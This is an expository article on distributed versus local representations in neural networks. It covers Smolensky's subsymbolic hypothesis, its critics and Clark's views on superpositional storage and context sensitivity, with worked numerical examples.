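# Distributed representations and the question of whether neural networks represent concepts as people do

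## Local and distributed representations

In a distributed representation, a neural network encodes each thing as a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. The idea is central to connectionism, the movement in cognitive science that tries to explain mental abilities with artificial neural networks. Around 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky and the philosopher Andy Clark concluded from it that the inner workings of a network need not match the concepts people consciously use. Later researchers looked inside networks that had learned to classify photographs and reported single units that respond to chairs, wheels or the heads of dogs. Some concluded that such networks develop human concepts on their own. How far these views conflict depends on what "distributed" means and on what it would take for a network to have a concept.

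### Units, weights and activation vectors

A neural network is a large collection of simple computing elements, or units, with connections between them. At any moment each unit has an activation, which is just a number, often between 0 and 1. Each connection has a weight, also a number. Activity in the sending unit pushes the receiving unit up if the weight is positive and down if it is negative. Thomas and McClelland (2022), in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, write the total input to unit *i* as

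net_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j

where a_j is the activation of sending unit *j* and w_ij is the weight of the connection from *j* to *i*. A fixed function, for instance a threshold, turns this total into the unit's new activation.

Units usually form layers. The input layer takes in the data (such as the brightness of each pixel), the output layer gives the answer, and hidden layers lie in between. The networks of the 1980s typically had one hidden layer, while deep networks have tens or hundreds. In a network for images, the same small detector usually runs at every position in the picture, and researchers often count the whole detector, called a channel, as one unit.

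Nobody writes the weights in by hand. Training starts from random values, presents an example, compares the network's output with the right answer and nudges the weights to shrink the error. For a connection into an output unit, a simple version is the delta rule:

Δw_ij = η (t_i − a_i) a_j

Here t_i is the target activation, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the sending unit is inactive, a_j = 0 and the weight does not change. Hidden units have no targets, so an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the output error to calculate how much each of their incoming weights contributed to it. The designer therefore chooses the task and the examples, while training determines what the hidden units respond to. Researchers have to investigate whether any of these units corresponds to a human concept.

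A layer's activation vector is the list of its units' activations for one input. For a layer of four units, this vector is a point in a four-dimensional space with one axis per unit. Inputs that produce similar activations are near each other in this space. An early example is NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, it developed one characteristic pattern across all its hidden units for consonants and another for vowels, rather than a single unit for each.

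### Four animals on four units

The standard definitions come from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*. A local representation uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many elements stands for each entity, and each element helps to represent many entities. Suppose a network has four on/off units and must represent four animals:

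| Animal | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Puppy | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| Adult dog | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 |
| Kitten | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| Adult cat | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 |

The local code is now full, so a fifth animal needs a fifth unit. Four on/off units can take 2⁴ = 16 different patterns, so the distributed scheme can represent more animals without adding units. This advantage grows quickly with the number of units. Thirty units can represent thirty animals in a local scheme, but they allow about a billion patterns in a distributed one.

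Suppose the network now learns that puppies chew shoes, through an output unit whose weights all start at zero. With the local code, only the puppy unit's weight changes, so the network learns nothing about other animals. With the distributed code, the puppy activates units 1 and 3. At a learning rate of 0.5, each of their weights rises to 0.5, and the output for puppies becomes 1. The adult dog shares unit 1 with the puppy and the kitten shares unit 3, so each now gets an output of 0.5 without any training on either animal. The adult cat shares neither unit, so its output stays at 0. Hinton and colleagues similarly point out that someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will expect the same of gorillas, and that a network with overlapping patterns generalizes this way automatically.

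The spread can also cause errors. If the network next learns that kittens do not chew shoes, the correction lowers the weight from unit 3, and the output for puppies falls from 1 to 0.75. Harm caused by overlap in this way is called interference. In this case, more training on both facts corrects the error.

Losing a unit is also less serious in the distributed code. Without unit 1, the local code can no longer represent the puppy, but the four distributed patterns still differ from one another after the loss of any one unit. This robustness depends on leaving most of the sixteen possible patterns unused. If all sixteen stood for something, losing a single unit would merge them into eight indistinguishable pairs, so a network cannot maximize both capacity and robustness.

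The distributed code becomes ambiguous when two animals appear together. A puppy with an adult cat turns on all four units, and so does a kitten with an adult dog, so the activity alone doesn't show which pair is present. The local code keeps the two scenes apart. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem, because the representation fails to specify what goes with what. Their remedies are units for particular combinations, or separate groups of units for separate roles, such as who does the liking and what they like. The distributed code also limits what a later unit can pick out when the animals appear one at a time. The patterns for puppy and adult cat add up to the same total as those for kitten and adult dog, so no set of weights can make a single threshold unit fire for puppies and adult cats but not for kittens and adult dogs.

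Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, trained networks with 200 hidden units to hold lists of made-up words in memory, which required several words to be active at once. The 1,000 possible words each combined one of ten opening consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten endings. A network trained on 30 of these words recalled them but failed badly on new ones. One trained on 300 recalled new words very well, and its hidden units had become local codes. This result counts against the common view that networks generalise because their representations are distributed. The networks were small and did only one kind of memory task, but the results show that training can produce either local or distributed codes, depending on what the task demands.

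### Coarse coding

Each unit in the animal code is vague on its own. Unit 1, for example, is active for two animals, and only the combination of units identifies a single animal. Hinton and colleagues used a geometrical argument to show that this kind of vagueness can itself be an advantage.

Suppose a network must represent the position of a dot on a plane. A local representation divides the plane into small, non-overlapping zones and assigns one unit to each. A hundred units give a ten-by-ten grid, which distinguishes only ten positions along each axis. Accuracy grows with the square root of the number of units, or with the *k*th root in a space of *k* dimensions, so adding units improves accuracy more slowly in higher dimensions.

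Coarse coding gives each unit a large circular zone and lets the zones overlap. Whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, some unit switches on or off and the overall pattern changes. Let the accuracy *a* be the number of different patterns the dot produces as it travels a standard distance. Its path cuts through every zone whose centre lies within one radius *r* of the line. Those centres fill a strip whose width is proportional to *r*, so with *n* units

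a ∝ n r

In *k* dimensions the strip becomes a cylinder whose cross-section grows as r^(k−1), and

a ∝ n r^(k−1)

Doubling the radius therefore doubles the accuracy on a plane. For a feature with six parameters, such as a short edge at some position and orientation in three-dimensional space, doubling the radius multiplies accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* points out that in one dimension *r* drops out of the formula, so widening the zones does not improve accuracy.

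Widening the zones in which units respond improves accuracy but reduces resolution. Accuracy depends on how far one dot must move before the code changes, and resolution depends on how close two dots can be before they can no longer be told apart in the code. Hinton and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a zone should be about as wide as the usual gap between features present at the same time. Neighbouring dots also activate nearly the same units and so tend to have similar effects, which suits spatial tasks but few others.

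That last limit suggests an objection. Words with similar spellings often have unrelated meanings, so one might expect a distributed code to be hopeless at linking the two. Hinton and colleagues tested the intuition on a network with a middle layer in which each unit comes on for any of *w* different words and supports every feature of meaning that any of those words has. A feature becomes active only if all *u* of the middle units that a word switches on support it. If a proportion *p* of words have a given feature, the chance that it comes on by mistake is

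f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

With p = 0.01, u = 10 and w = 40, the network has four times as many words as middle units, and *f* is about 0.000013. The intuition is wrong, at least when each feature belongs to few words.

Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network of this type on twenty words, with twenty units in the middle layer, as many as a local code would need. It gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit made the network slightly less reliable on several words, but it could still produce the meaning of every word. In 10,000 tests after such damage, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning of another word. They compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which people with certain brain injuries may read "peach" aloud as "apricot".

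### What "distributed" can mean

The 1986 definition has two parts, and later writers have used one or the other, or a third idea that follows from neither. The philosopher Tim van Gelder surveyed these uses in 1991. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, the weakest sense he found was "extended", which means only that each item is represented by many units. A network that gave each animal ten units of its own would qualify. It would survive damage well but generalise no better than a local code, because the animals would share no units.

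Van Gelder preferred a stronger criterion for distributed representation, called superposition, in which different items use the same resources, either as patterns over the same units or as associations in the same weights. Clark's account of concepts starts from this kind of storage. Superposition comes in degrees. LibreTexts objects that it is not unique to connectionism, since older psychological models that define each concept as a list of features also use one feature for many concepts.

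In the third usage, a representation is distributed if no unit means anything by itself. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, considers this the only real difference between local and distributed codes. His example is a well-known model of reading with units for letters and units for words. Each word involves several letter units and each letter unit is used for many words, so the letter layer fits the 1986 definition, but every unit in it has a clear meaning. The same is true of the animal code, where unit 1 stands for dogs of any age, unit 2 for cats, unit 3 for the young and unit 4 for adults.

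It is easy to build a code whose individual units don't match ordinary concepts. For example, two units whose activations can be negative could represent a puppy as (1, 0), an adult dog as (0, 1), a kitten as (0, −1) and an adult cat as (−1, 0). Unit 1 is then high for puppies, low for adult cats and neutral for the rest, which matches no ordinary concept. But the sum of the two activations is 1 for both dogs and −1 for both cats, and the first minus the second is 1 for the young animals and −1 for the adults. The code therefore still represents species and age as directions, which are weighted combinations of units that can be treated as new axes. This case matters to anyone who wants to know what single units represent, but *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, treats it as trivial because rotating the axes doesn't change the geometry. The note focuses on a different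 complication, the packing of more features into a layer than it has units.

In his lecture, Hinton clears up much of the confusion by noting that "distributed" describes a relation between two sets of things, such as concepts and units. Using the word without naming both sets is like calling an object "moving" without saying relative to what. The four-unit code is distributed with respect to the animals and local with respect to species and age. Similarly, a unit for dog heads could be a local code for dog heads and one small part of a distributed code for a dog in a park.

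### What a concept does, and four kinds of resemblance

Judging whether a network has a person's concepts requires some idea of what concepts are for. Their obvious use is sorting things, and Solomon, Medin and Lynch (1999) complain in *Concepts Do More Than Categorize* that psychologists long studied little else. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that concepts support inference and planning. Someone who recognises a bird can expect it to fly off and plan for that. Concepts also recombine. On an influential view, a person who can think that the puppy is asleep and that the cat is hungry must also be able to think that the puppy is hungry. If a unit activates for dogs and nothing else, that shows it can sort dogs from other things, but not that it can support inference, planning or recombination.

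A network could resemble a person in four ways, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

The units in a local representation might function as concepts. In the four-unit code, unit 1 could be the concept of a dog, though the case would be much stronger if later layers also used that unit in inferences about dogs.

Concepts might instead correspond to directions in the activation space, while individual units have no particular meaning, as in the two-unit code. Concepts can then be combined by adding their representations. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives an example in which the sum of a network's representations of an elephant and a pink ball approximates its representation of an image containing both.

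A third possibility is that the network uses different evidence than people do. People tell a dog from a cat largely by looking at the animal, but a network might use the background, such as a lawn or a sofa. It could still have a unit or a direction that tracks dogs almost perfectly on ordinary photographs.

Finally, things that people find similar might lie close together in the network's activation space. This can hold even when no units match. In the four-unit code, the distance from puppy to adult dog is √2, from puppy to kitten √2, and from puppy to adult cat 2. The two-unit code gives the same distances for every pair of animals, although it has half as many units and none of them stands for dogs.

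## Smolensky's subsymbolic hypothesis

Connectionists in the 1980s disagreed about what a single unit should stand for. Some built networks in which each unit stood for a word or a familiar concept. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that such networks could never explain the more complex parts of human thought. He proposed that a concept is a pattern over many units, each of which stands for something finer than the concepts people consciously use. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published his article with commentaries by other researchers, many of them critical.

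Smolensky wanted to state the position clearly and left others to argue that it was true. He was far from certain that connectionist models had enough computational power for high-level thought, and he expected a substantial empirical test to be at least a decade away.

### Conscious rules and intuition

Smolensky's argument starts from knowledge that people put into words for others to use, such as scientific laws or the rules of an organization. Different people can apply it and reach the same result, even with little experience of the task. Smolensky calls the part of the mind that does this the conscious rule interpreter. Its rules use the concepts with which people consciously think about a task, so he places them at what he calls the conceptual level.

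Smolensky attributes perception, practised movement and most skilled behaviour to an intuitive processor. Fluent speakers, for example, don't consult a grammar, and an experienced physicist may see the answer to a problem before working through any equations. A beginner relies on the rule interpreter, and the intuitive processor takes over with practice.

Cognitive scientists traditionally held that intuition also follows rules, only unconsciously. On this view, the expert physicist runs a faster version of the novice's program, with symbols that refer to essentially the same concepts. Smolensky calls this the unconscious rule interpretation hypothesis and rejects it. Artificial intelligence systems built on it seemed too brittle to model real expertise, writing out common sense as rules looked impractical, and the hypothesis had contributed almost nothing to understanding how the brain represents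 knowledge. He offers these problems as reasons to try another approach and does not claim that they refute the hypothesis.

Smolensky did not see copying the brain directly as an alternative, because nobody knew what architecture it uses for language, problem solving and most other tasks.

### The three parts of the hypothesis

Smolensky's replacement has three parts, which he numbers 8a, 8b and 8c. According to 8a, the state of the intuitive processor at any moment is an activation vector. An equation determines how the activations change over time. The constants in that equation are the weights, which hold the system's knowledge. Another equation determines how the weights change during learning.

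This leaves open what each activation means. The simplest answer is that a unit means roughly what a word means, and that the weight between two units reflects how strongly people associate the two concepts. Smolensky calls this the conceptual unit hypothesis. He grants that such a network might explain how quickly people name words, or which letters they tend to see in a given context. But he denies that it could answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical. One obstacle is the binding problem, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would activate the same units.

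Smolensky rejects the hypothesis because complex behaviour needs complexity somewhere in the system. Traditional programs use symbols with simple meanings and get their power from complicated operations on those symbols. A connectionist unit can only add up its inputs and apply a fixed function, so Smolensky concludes that the complexity has to lie in the meanings. He therefore proposes 8b, the subconceptual unit hypothesis, which says that the concepts people consciously use for a task correspond to complex patterns over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns.

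In the last part, 8c, Smolensky proposes that a complete, formal and precise description of intuition is generally tractable only at the level of units, which he calls the subconceptual level. A description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or only approximately right.

Smolensky needs 8c to rule out the view that networks are just hardware for running symbolic programs. Networks and conventional computers can simulate each other, but he thinks this doesn't settle whether that view is right. When a conventional program simulates a network, its symbols stand for activations and weights, not for dogs or coffee. He writes that it would be a defeat for his research programme if networks turned out merely to implement exact symbolic programs.

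### Do simple operations require complex meanings?

Simple operations don't necessarily require complex meanings, because a network can also gain complexity by adding units. In the four-unit animal code, no single threshold unit can respond to puppies and adult cats while ignoring kittens and adult dogs, but a network with two hidden units can. One hidden unit fires only when units 1 and 3 are both active, which happens only for puppies. The other fires only when units 2 and 4 are both active, which happens only for adult cats. An output unit fires if either hidden unit does. Every unit performs a simple sum, yet the hidden units stand for "puppy" and "adult cat".

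The same construction works for any yes-or-no rule over on/off inputs, with one hidden unit for each combination of inputs that should produce a yes. Simple operations therefore don't rule out units with familiar meanings. But with thirty inputs, the rule "output yes if an odd number of inputs are on" needs more than 500 million hidden units when built this way. Smolensky's inference is more convincing as a claim about efficiency, and whether training avoids word-like units is then an empirical question. The small network that learned to recall unfamiliar made-up words is a counterexample to any strict version of the inference, since its hidden units became local codes.

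The conceptual unit hypothesis also combines two separable ideas, that units have the meanings of words and that weights measure association. Later in the article, Smolensky points out that in the networks he favours, the right weight between two units typically depends on all the other weights. Units with the meanings of words could also have weights of that kind, and his objection to networks of associations would not apply to them.

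Several commentators argued that fine-grained meanings are not unique to networks. Prince and Pinker, in *Subsymbols aren't much good outside of a symbol-processing architecture*, note that linguists had long used rules over features of sound that speakers are not aware of. Antony and Levine, in *On the proper treatment of the connection between connectionism and symbolism*, add the example of theories that break word meanings into hidden components. Smolensky avoids this objection partly by defining the symbolic paradigm to exclude most of formal linguistics. Someone could accept that intuition uses unfamiliar features and still believe that it applies rules to them.

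### The past tense of "go"

Smolensky's main example of subconceptual features is a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland built in 1986 to turn English verbs into their past tense. People describe the task with words such as "go" and "went", but the network has no unit for either. Its units stand for short sequences of sound features, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". These features describe the position of the lips and tongue. The network represents "go" as a pattern of activity across many of these units, and it uses many of the same units for other verbs.

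Because the verbs share weights, learning one can interfere with another. Smolensky uses this interference to explain why many children say "went" at first, then "goed", and later "went" again. A young child knows few verbs, most of them irregular, and the weights that produce "went" work well enough. Then the child learns many regular verbs, which push the weights strongly towards "-ed", and the network needs further training to cancel that ending for "go".

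Prince and Pinker reply that the explanation depends on a shift from mostly irregular to mostly regular verbs, and that no such shift occurs. They think children first memorise past forms and then acquire a rule. They also criticise the model's features. Each unit has to encode a sound together with its neighbours, because the model has no other way to represent order. As a result, "slit" and "silt" are no more alike in the model than "bird" and "clam". The model can also blend competing answers, giving "membled" as the past tense of "mail". These problems come from one particular set of features, but they show that a finer code isn't necessarily better.

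A more basic limitation of the example is that Rumelhart and McClelland chose the features themselves, adapting them from existing linguistic theory. Their model shows that a network can use subconceptual units, but not that training would produce them.

### Coffee with and without a cup

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that thoughts have parts, which can also appear in other thoughts. Thinking of a cup with coffee, for example, involves thinking of coffee. Smolensky answered that patterns of activity also have parts, or constituents, although these differ from the words in a sentence. To find them, he subtracted the representation of a cup without coffee from the representation of a cup with coffee, a procedure Pylyshyn had suggested in a 1984 debate.

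The table applies this to the features Smolensky lists, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one.

| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Brown liquid with a flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
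| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The five remaining features represent coffee in a cup. The curved sides and bottom come from the shape of the cup, and contact with porcelain involves the cup as much as the coffee.

Starting from a can, a tree or a man gives a different result. Coffee in a can is usually a dry powder, so the subtraction might leave the burnt smell but none of the features of hot brown liquid. Coffee on a tree is a fruit and has none of these features. Smolensky concludes that there is no single pattern for coffee. The patterns from different contexts have a family resemblance, and where they overlap they have similar effects on later processing. In a symbolic program, the context of the word "coffee" is the other symbols around it, whereas in Smolensky's networks the context changes the pattern for coffee itself. Clark later built on this example in his own account of concepts.

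The strength of this effect depends on which features the units represent. Smolensky made up the list for illustration and says that real subconceptual features should be finer. If the list included "made from the coffee plant", that feature would remain after every subtraction and would look much like a unit for coffee. The example therefore shows that a network could do without a fixed representation of coffee, but not that it must. In the case of the elephant and the pink ball, the combined pattern is approximately the sum of the two separate patterns, which suggests that each changes little when the other is present. Smolensky was also working on a more exact way to combine patterns, called tensor products, as part of the wider dispute about recombining concepts.

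### Three levels and a comparison with physics

Smolensky places the subconceptual level between the conceptual level and the level of neurons. Like the cortex, his networks have many continuously varying quantities and store knowledge in adjustable connections. Unlike neurons, their units have no location in space, send only one type of signal and combine their inputs very simply. He considers the networks closer to the brain in how they process information, but closer to the conceptual level in what their units mean, since modellers mostly take those meanings from theories of the task.

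Smolensky compares symbolic models to classical mechanics and connectionist models to quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics describes billiard balls very well but electrons badly, and quantum mechanics explains why classical mechanics works where it does. He likewise expects symbolic models to describe conscious rule-following well but intuition only roughly.

In Smolensky's account, conscious rule-following and practiced skill run on the same network. A person who learns a rule in words stores it as a pattern of activity. To follow the rule, the network retrieves the pattern and holds it steady while carrying out the instruction, one rule at a time. Repeated practice builds weights that lead directly from the situation to the response, so the steady pattern no longer has time to form. Smolensky suggests that only large, long-lasting patterns can enter consciousness, which would explain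 why experts stop being aware of the rules they once followed.

Antony and Levine ask what it could mean for a symbolic model to be approximately true on this account. If structured symbols play no part in the real process, the model may give the right outputs, but its explanation of them is false. If they do play a part, the network implements a symbolic program after all.

Dietrich and Fields, in *Some assumptions underlying Smolensky's treatment of connectionism*, raise a different objection to 8c. They argue that anyone who knows the equations for the units, and which patterns stand for which concepts, could calculate what happens at the conceptual level to any precision. This is correct, but Smolensky wrote that precise descriptions at that level are not generally *tractable*. Read this way, 8c is a claim about whether manageable laws exist for concepts, and the answer can vary from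 one network to another.

### When concepts obey exact laws

One class of networks does have exact laws for concepts, as Smolensky acknowledges in Section 9 of the article. Suppose each unit's new activation is just a weighted sum of the current activations, with no threshold. If **x** is the activation vector and *W* the table of weights, the next state is

**x**′ = *W***x**

Let there be as many concepts as units, each with its own pattern, and suppose no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Put the patterns side by side as the columns of a table *P*. Every state is then a mixture **x** = *P***c**, where **c** lists how strongly each concept is present. Substituting this into the equation gives

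**c**′ = (*P*⁻¹*WP*)**c**

The concepts influence one another through fixed weights, exactly as the units do. Each concept can be a pattern over many units, as 8b requires, but a complete and precise law still holds at the conceptual level, so 8c is false for this network.

Purely linear networks can't do much, however, and most useful networks apply a threshold or a similar function to each sum. If a unit needs a total input of 1 to fire, and the patterns for cup and coffee each supply 0.6, neither pattern makes the unit fire alone, but together they do. The effect of coffee then depends on what accompanies it, so the simple law for concepts fails. The case for 8c depends on these nonlinear steps and is stronger for networks where they make a large difference.

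Smolensky describes two small networks in which rules and concepts appear only as approximations. One, which he built with Mary Riley, answers questions about an electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistor increases. Some units record whether a quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Others stand for combinations of changes that the laws of physics allow. Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance, is spread over many of these combination units rather than held in one.

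The units change hundreds of times before the network settles on an answer. Parts of the answer become fixed in nearly the order a symbolic program would infer them. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always answers correctly, as if it contained Ohm's law as a rule. Given contradictory information, it satisfies as many constraints as it can, even if that means violating the law. The builders put in the network's expertise by hand, so the example shows how rule-like behaviour can emerge from many small constraints but not how a network might learn that behaviour.

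The other network, from work by Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, deals with rooms. People described imagined rooms using forty features, such as having a window or containing a toilet. The researchers gave each feature one unit and set the weights according to which features tended to occur together. The network then looks for a combination with high "harmony", a measure of how well its features fit together. In a simple version,

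*H* = Σ *w*_ij *a*_i *a*_j

where the sum runs over each pair of units once. If the weight between toilet and bathtub were 2, and that between toilet and oven −3, a room with a toilet and a bathtub would score 2, while one with a toilet and an oven would score −3.

Given a room with a ceiling and an oven, the network infers that it also contains a coffee cup and a coffee pot, but no fireplace or computer. Typical bathrooms and offices are peaks of harmony, and a bathroom without a bathtub scores distinctly lower. Smolensky says the network behaves as though it had a concept of a bathroom, although this is only an approximate description of its behavior.

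The rooms network is his clearest demonstration that a concept can guide inference without having a unit of its own. But its units stand for ordinary concepts such as toilet, oven and window, so they are subconceptual only in relation to kinds of room.

### Finding out what a unit means

Smolensky admitted that there was no systematic or general way to say which features the units represent, or which patterns correspond to which concepts. He proposed three methods and described their success so far as modest at best.

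Modellers could borrow features from existing theories, as Rumelhart and McClelland had done with the sounds of verbs. They could train a network and analyse its hidden units to look for general principles behind the representations it had learned. Or they could work backwards from human behaviour. Multidimensional scaling, a technique developed by the psychologist Roger Shepard, uses people's judgments of how similar pairs of things are to assign each thing a point, with similar things close together. Each point's coordinates could then serve as an activation vector. Smolensky wanted a version of the technique based on a connectionist model of how people make the judgments.

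Similarity judgments alone cannot show what individual units mean, because very different codes, such as the four-unit and two-unit animal codes, can produce the same distances. Modern comparisons of similarity in networks and people have the same limitation. Of Smolensky's three methods, only the analysis of hidden units examines how training has changed each unit.

### Caloric and the butler's pantry

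The philosopher Stephen Stich thought that Smolensky had underestimated how radical his proposal was. In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, he compares concept-based psychology to the theory of caloric, an invisible fluid once believed to cause heat. Caloric theory supported a sophisticated and increasingly accurate research programme, but scientists abandoned it for the theory that heat is molecular motion and concluded that caloric did not exist. Stich argues that if Smolensky is right that psychological laws about concepts are only rough approximations, the symbols in those laws may not exist either.

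Stich recognises that a false theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but the planets exist. Still, Stich thinks nothing in a network is similar enough to a mental symbol to count as one, though he calls this a judgment call. In a symbolic model, a person who stops believing that a hippie touched a debutante adds a "not" to a stored sentence, and a person who learns about echidnas gains a new symbol for them. When a network learns either fact, weights change throughout the network, and typically no identifiable group of units comes to represent echidnas.

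But widespread changes in weights don't establish this. A network could adjust thousands of weights and then produce a stable pattern of activity whenever echidnas come up. Smolensky identifies concepts with such patterns, and he allows that conceptual descriptions of conscious rule-following can be quite accurate. He also says that lower-level theories more often explain where higher-level theories succeed and fail than replace them. This makes concepts look more like Ptolemy's planets than like caloric, provided reasonably stable patterns can be found in real networks. If the pattern for coffee had almost nothing in common from one context to the next, Stich's conclusion would be harder to reject.

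John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had more practical doubts. In *Epistemological challenges for connectionism*, he considered a subsymbolic level plausible enough to explore, but found it somewhat implausible that the connectionism of the time could model it. His own work pursued the opposite conjecture, that even creativity can be programmed with symbols.

McCarthy objects that the rooms network can only represent properties of a single room. A butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, so recognising one requires representing relations between rooms. He suspects that the whole network would have to be replaced to do this. He also points out that an English speaker who is told that, in Chinese names, Q sounds roughly like "ch" and X like "sh" can immediately read such names aloud. NETtalk had about 20,000 weights and needed considerable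 training, and McCarthy doubts that people learn the new rule by instantly changing thousands of connections.

Smolensky's account of conscious rules can answer the example of Chinese names. The reader stores the instruction as a pattern, retrieves it when a Q appears and only gradually develops the weights for fluent reading. But Smolensky concedes that connectionists could not yet build a network that interprets verbal instructions in this way. Present-day language models can interpret such instructions, and can also answer questions about which room lies between two others. McCarthy's examples therefore showed gaps in the networks of 1988, such as the rooms network's inability to represent a butler's pantry, but not a limit on networks in general.

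### What 8b predicts about single units

If 8b is correct, a unit in a model of intuition should be active in the patterns for many concepts, and a concept that people consciously use for the task should involve many units. People should usually need terms from outside the task's familiar vocabulary to describe what one unit responds to. Smolensky does not say how many units a concept needs or how many exceptions the hypothesis allows.

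In Smolensky's examples, units stand for definite features, such as a sequence of sounds. Lloyd, in *Connectionism in the golden age of cognitive science*, notes that other connectionist codes gave single units no interpretation. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *On the proper treatment of Smolensky*, suggest a reading in between, on which a unit with a certain activation can always be said to represent the set of all inputs that produce it, but that set need not correspond to any feature that stays the same across contexts.

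The prediction is harder to test because it refers to the concepts of the task. In a network that sorts photographs into cars and other vehicles, a unit for wheels could count as subconceptual, because a wheel is only part of what makes something a car. If the task is to name everything in the picture, "wheel" is one of the task's concepts, and the same unit would be evidence against 8b. A unit that responds only to cars would count against 8b in either case, especially if the network needed no other units to recognise them.

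Even then, one such network would not refute a hypothesis about human intuition. Smolensky knew that other connectionists were deliberately building networks with one unit per concept, which he regarded as a different approach. It would be a more serious challenge if training on a difficult task regularly produced simple units with the meanings of ordinary words, without anyone designing them that way, because that would remove his main reason for expecting subconceptual units.

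## Clark on shared storage, context and having a concept

Smolensky's hypothesis concerns what units and patterns mean. Andy Clark, a philosopher then at the University of Sussex, came to think that how a network stores its knowledge matters more. He also asked what must be true of a system for it to have a concept, a question Smolensky had largely left alone. In *Microcognition* (1989), *Associative Engines* (1993) and several papers, he developed an answer under which having a concept depends little on how tasks are divided among the system's units.

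In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of Clark's *Associative Engines*, Stich (1994) identifies three features of connectionist models that Clark values. The models store many items in the same weights, their representations vary with context, and learning can change what the models can represent.

### Many facts in the same weights

Clark calls the first feature superpositional storage. Suppose, for example, that four input units, each set to 1 or −1, feed a single output unit. The network has to store whether three statements are true (1) or false (−1), and the statements' input codes are arbitrary.

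| Statement | Input code | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Cats have gills | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 |
| Fish have gills | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 |

One way to store them is to multiply each code by its answer, add up the results and divide by four:

w_j = ¼ Σ_p y_p x_pj

Here y_p is the answer to statement *p*, and x_pj is the activation of input unit *j* for that statement. The four weights are ¼, ¾, −¼ and ¼. The code for "dogs have fur" produces ¼ + ¾ − ¼ + ¼ = 1, and the other two codes also give the right answers. Each weight is a sum of contributions from all three statements, so none belongs to just one of them.

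In *Minimal Rationalism*, Clark says that networks generalise as they do because of this kind of storage. A cue that fits several stored items produces something like their average. In the example, the incomplete input 1, 1, 0, 0 fits the statements about dogs and fish, which are both true, and the output is 1. The input 1, 0, 1, 0 fits the statements about dogs and cats, one true and one false, and the output is 0.

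The codes a network learns are usually less arbitrary than these. Clark stresses that similar contents tend to get similar patterns, so the form of a representation carries information about what it stands for. In his example of a network for letter shapes, the pattern for E is closer to the pattern for F than to the pattern for C.

Green (1994), another reviewer of *Associative Engines*, objects that this similarity comes from shared strokes. Single units could stand for those strokes, much as the units in the four-animal code stand for species and age. So the use of similar patterns for similar things is not evidence that the units lack meanings of their own.

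### A new state for every occurrence of a word

Clark borrows the coffee example from Smolensky to explain context sensitivity, but his more extreme case is a network built by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman. It reads a sentence one word at a time and tries to predict the next word. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, gave the network a memory by feeding its hidden activations back into the hidden layer at the next step. In simplified form,

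**h**_t = f(*W***x**_t + *U***h**_(t−1))

where **x**_t is the current word, **h**_(t−1) is the hidden state left by the previous words, *W* and *U* are tables of weights, and *f* is the units' fixed function. In a later version from 1991, Elman used a main hidden layer of 70 units and copied their activations into 70 "context units" after each word.

One sentence for that version was "boys who Mary chases feed cats". To predict "feed" rather than "feeds", the network has to keep track of the plural "boys" while it processes "who Mary chases". The hidden state after "chases" must therefore differ from the state after the same word in a sentence about one boy. Clark concludes that every occurrence of a word has its own internal representation.

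These differences carry useful information. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained a network of this type on symbol strings from a small artificial grammar. The network could learn to recognise the grammar perfectly, and its hidden states carried information about the whole path through the string, as far as this helped with prediction.

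But the different states that a word produces still have something in common. In the equation, a given word always contributes the same term, *W***x**_t, before the context is added and *f* is applied. Elman also found that the hidden states clustered by the grammatical and semantic classes of words. The states for one word can thus vary within a fairly compact region of the activation space, and someone who identifies the concept with that region could still say that the network has one stable representation.

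### Learning without a starting vocabulary

Clark's third feature is a reply to Jerry Fodor, who argued that people learn concepts by forming hypotheses and testing them. A learner working out a new category might guess "green and square", and then "round and not yellow". To make these guesses, the learner must already have the concepts green, square, round and yellow. On this view, all learning recombines basic concepts that are innate.

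A stock of basic concepts limits the categories that can be built from it. Five basic yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 kinds of object. Combining them with "and", "or" and "not" allows about four billion categories, but if none of the five concerns size, no combination can separate a large green square from a small one.

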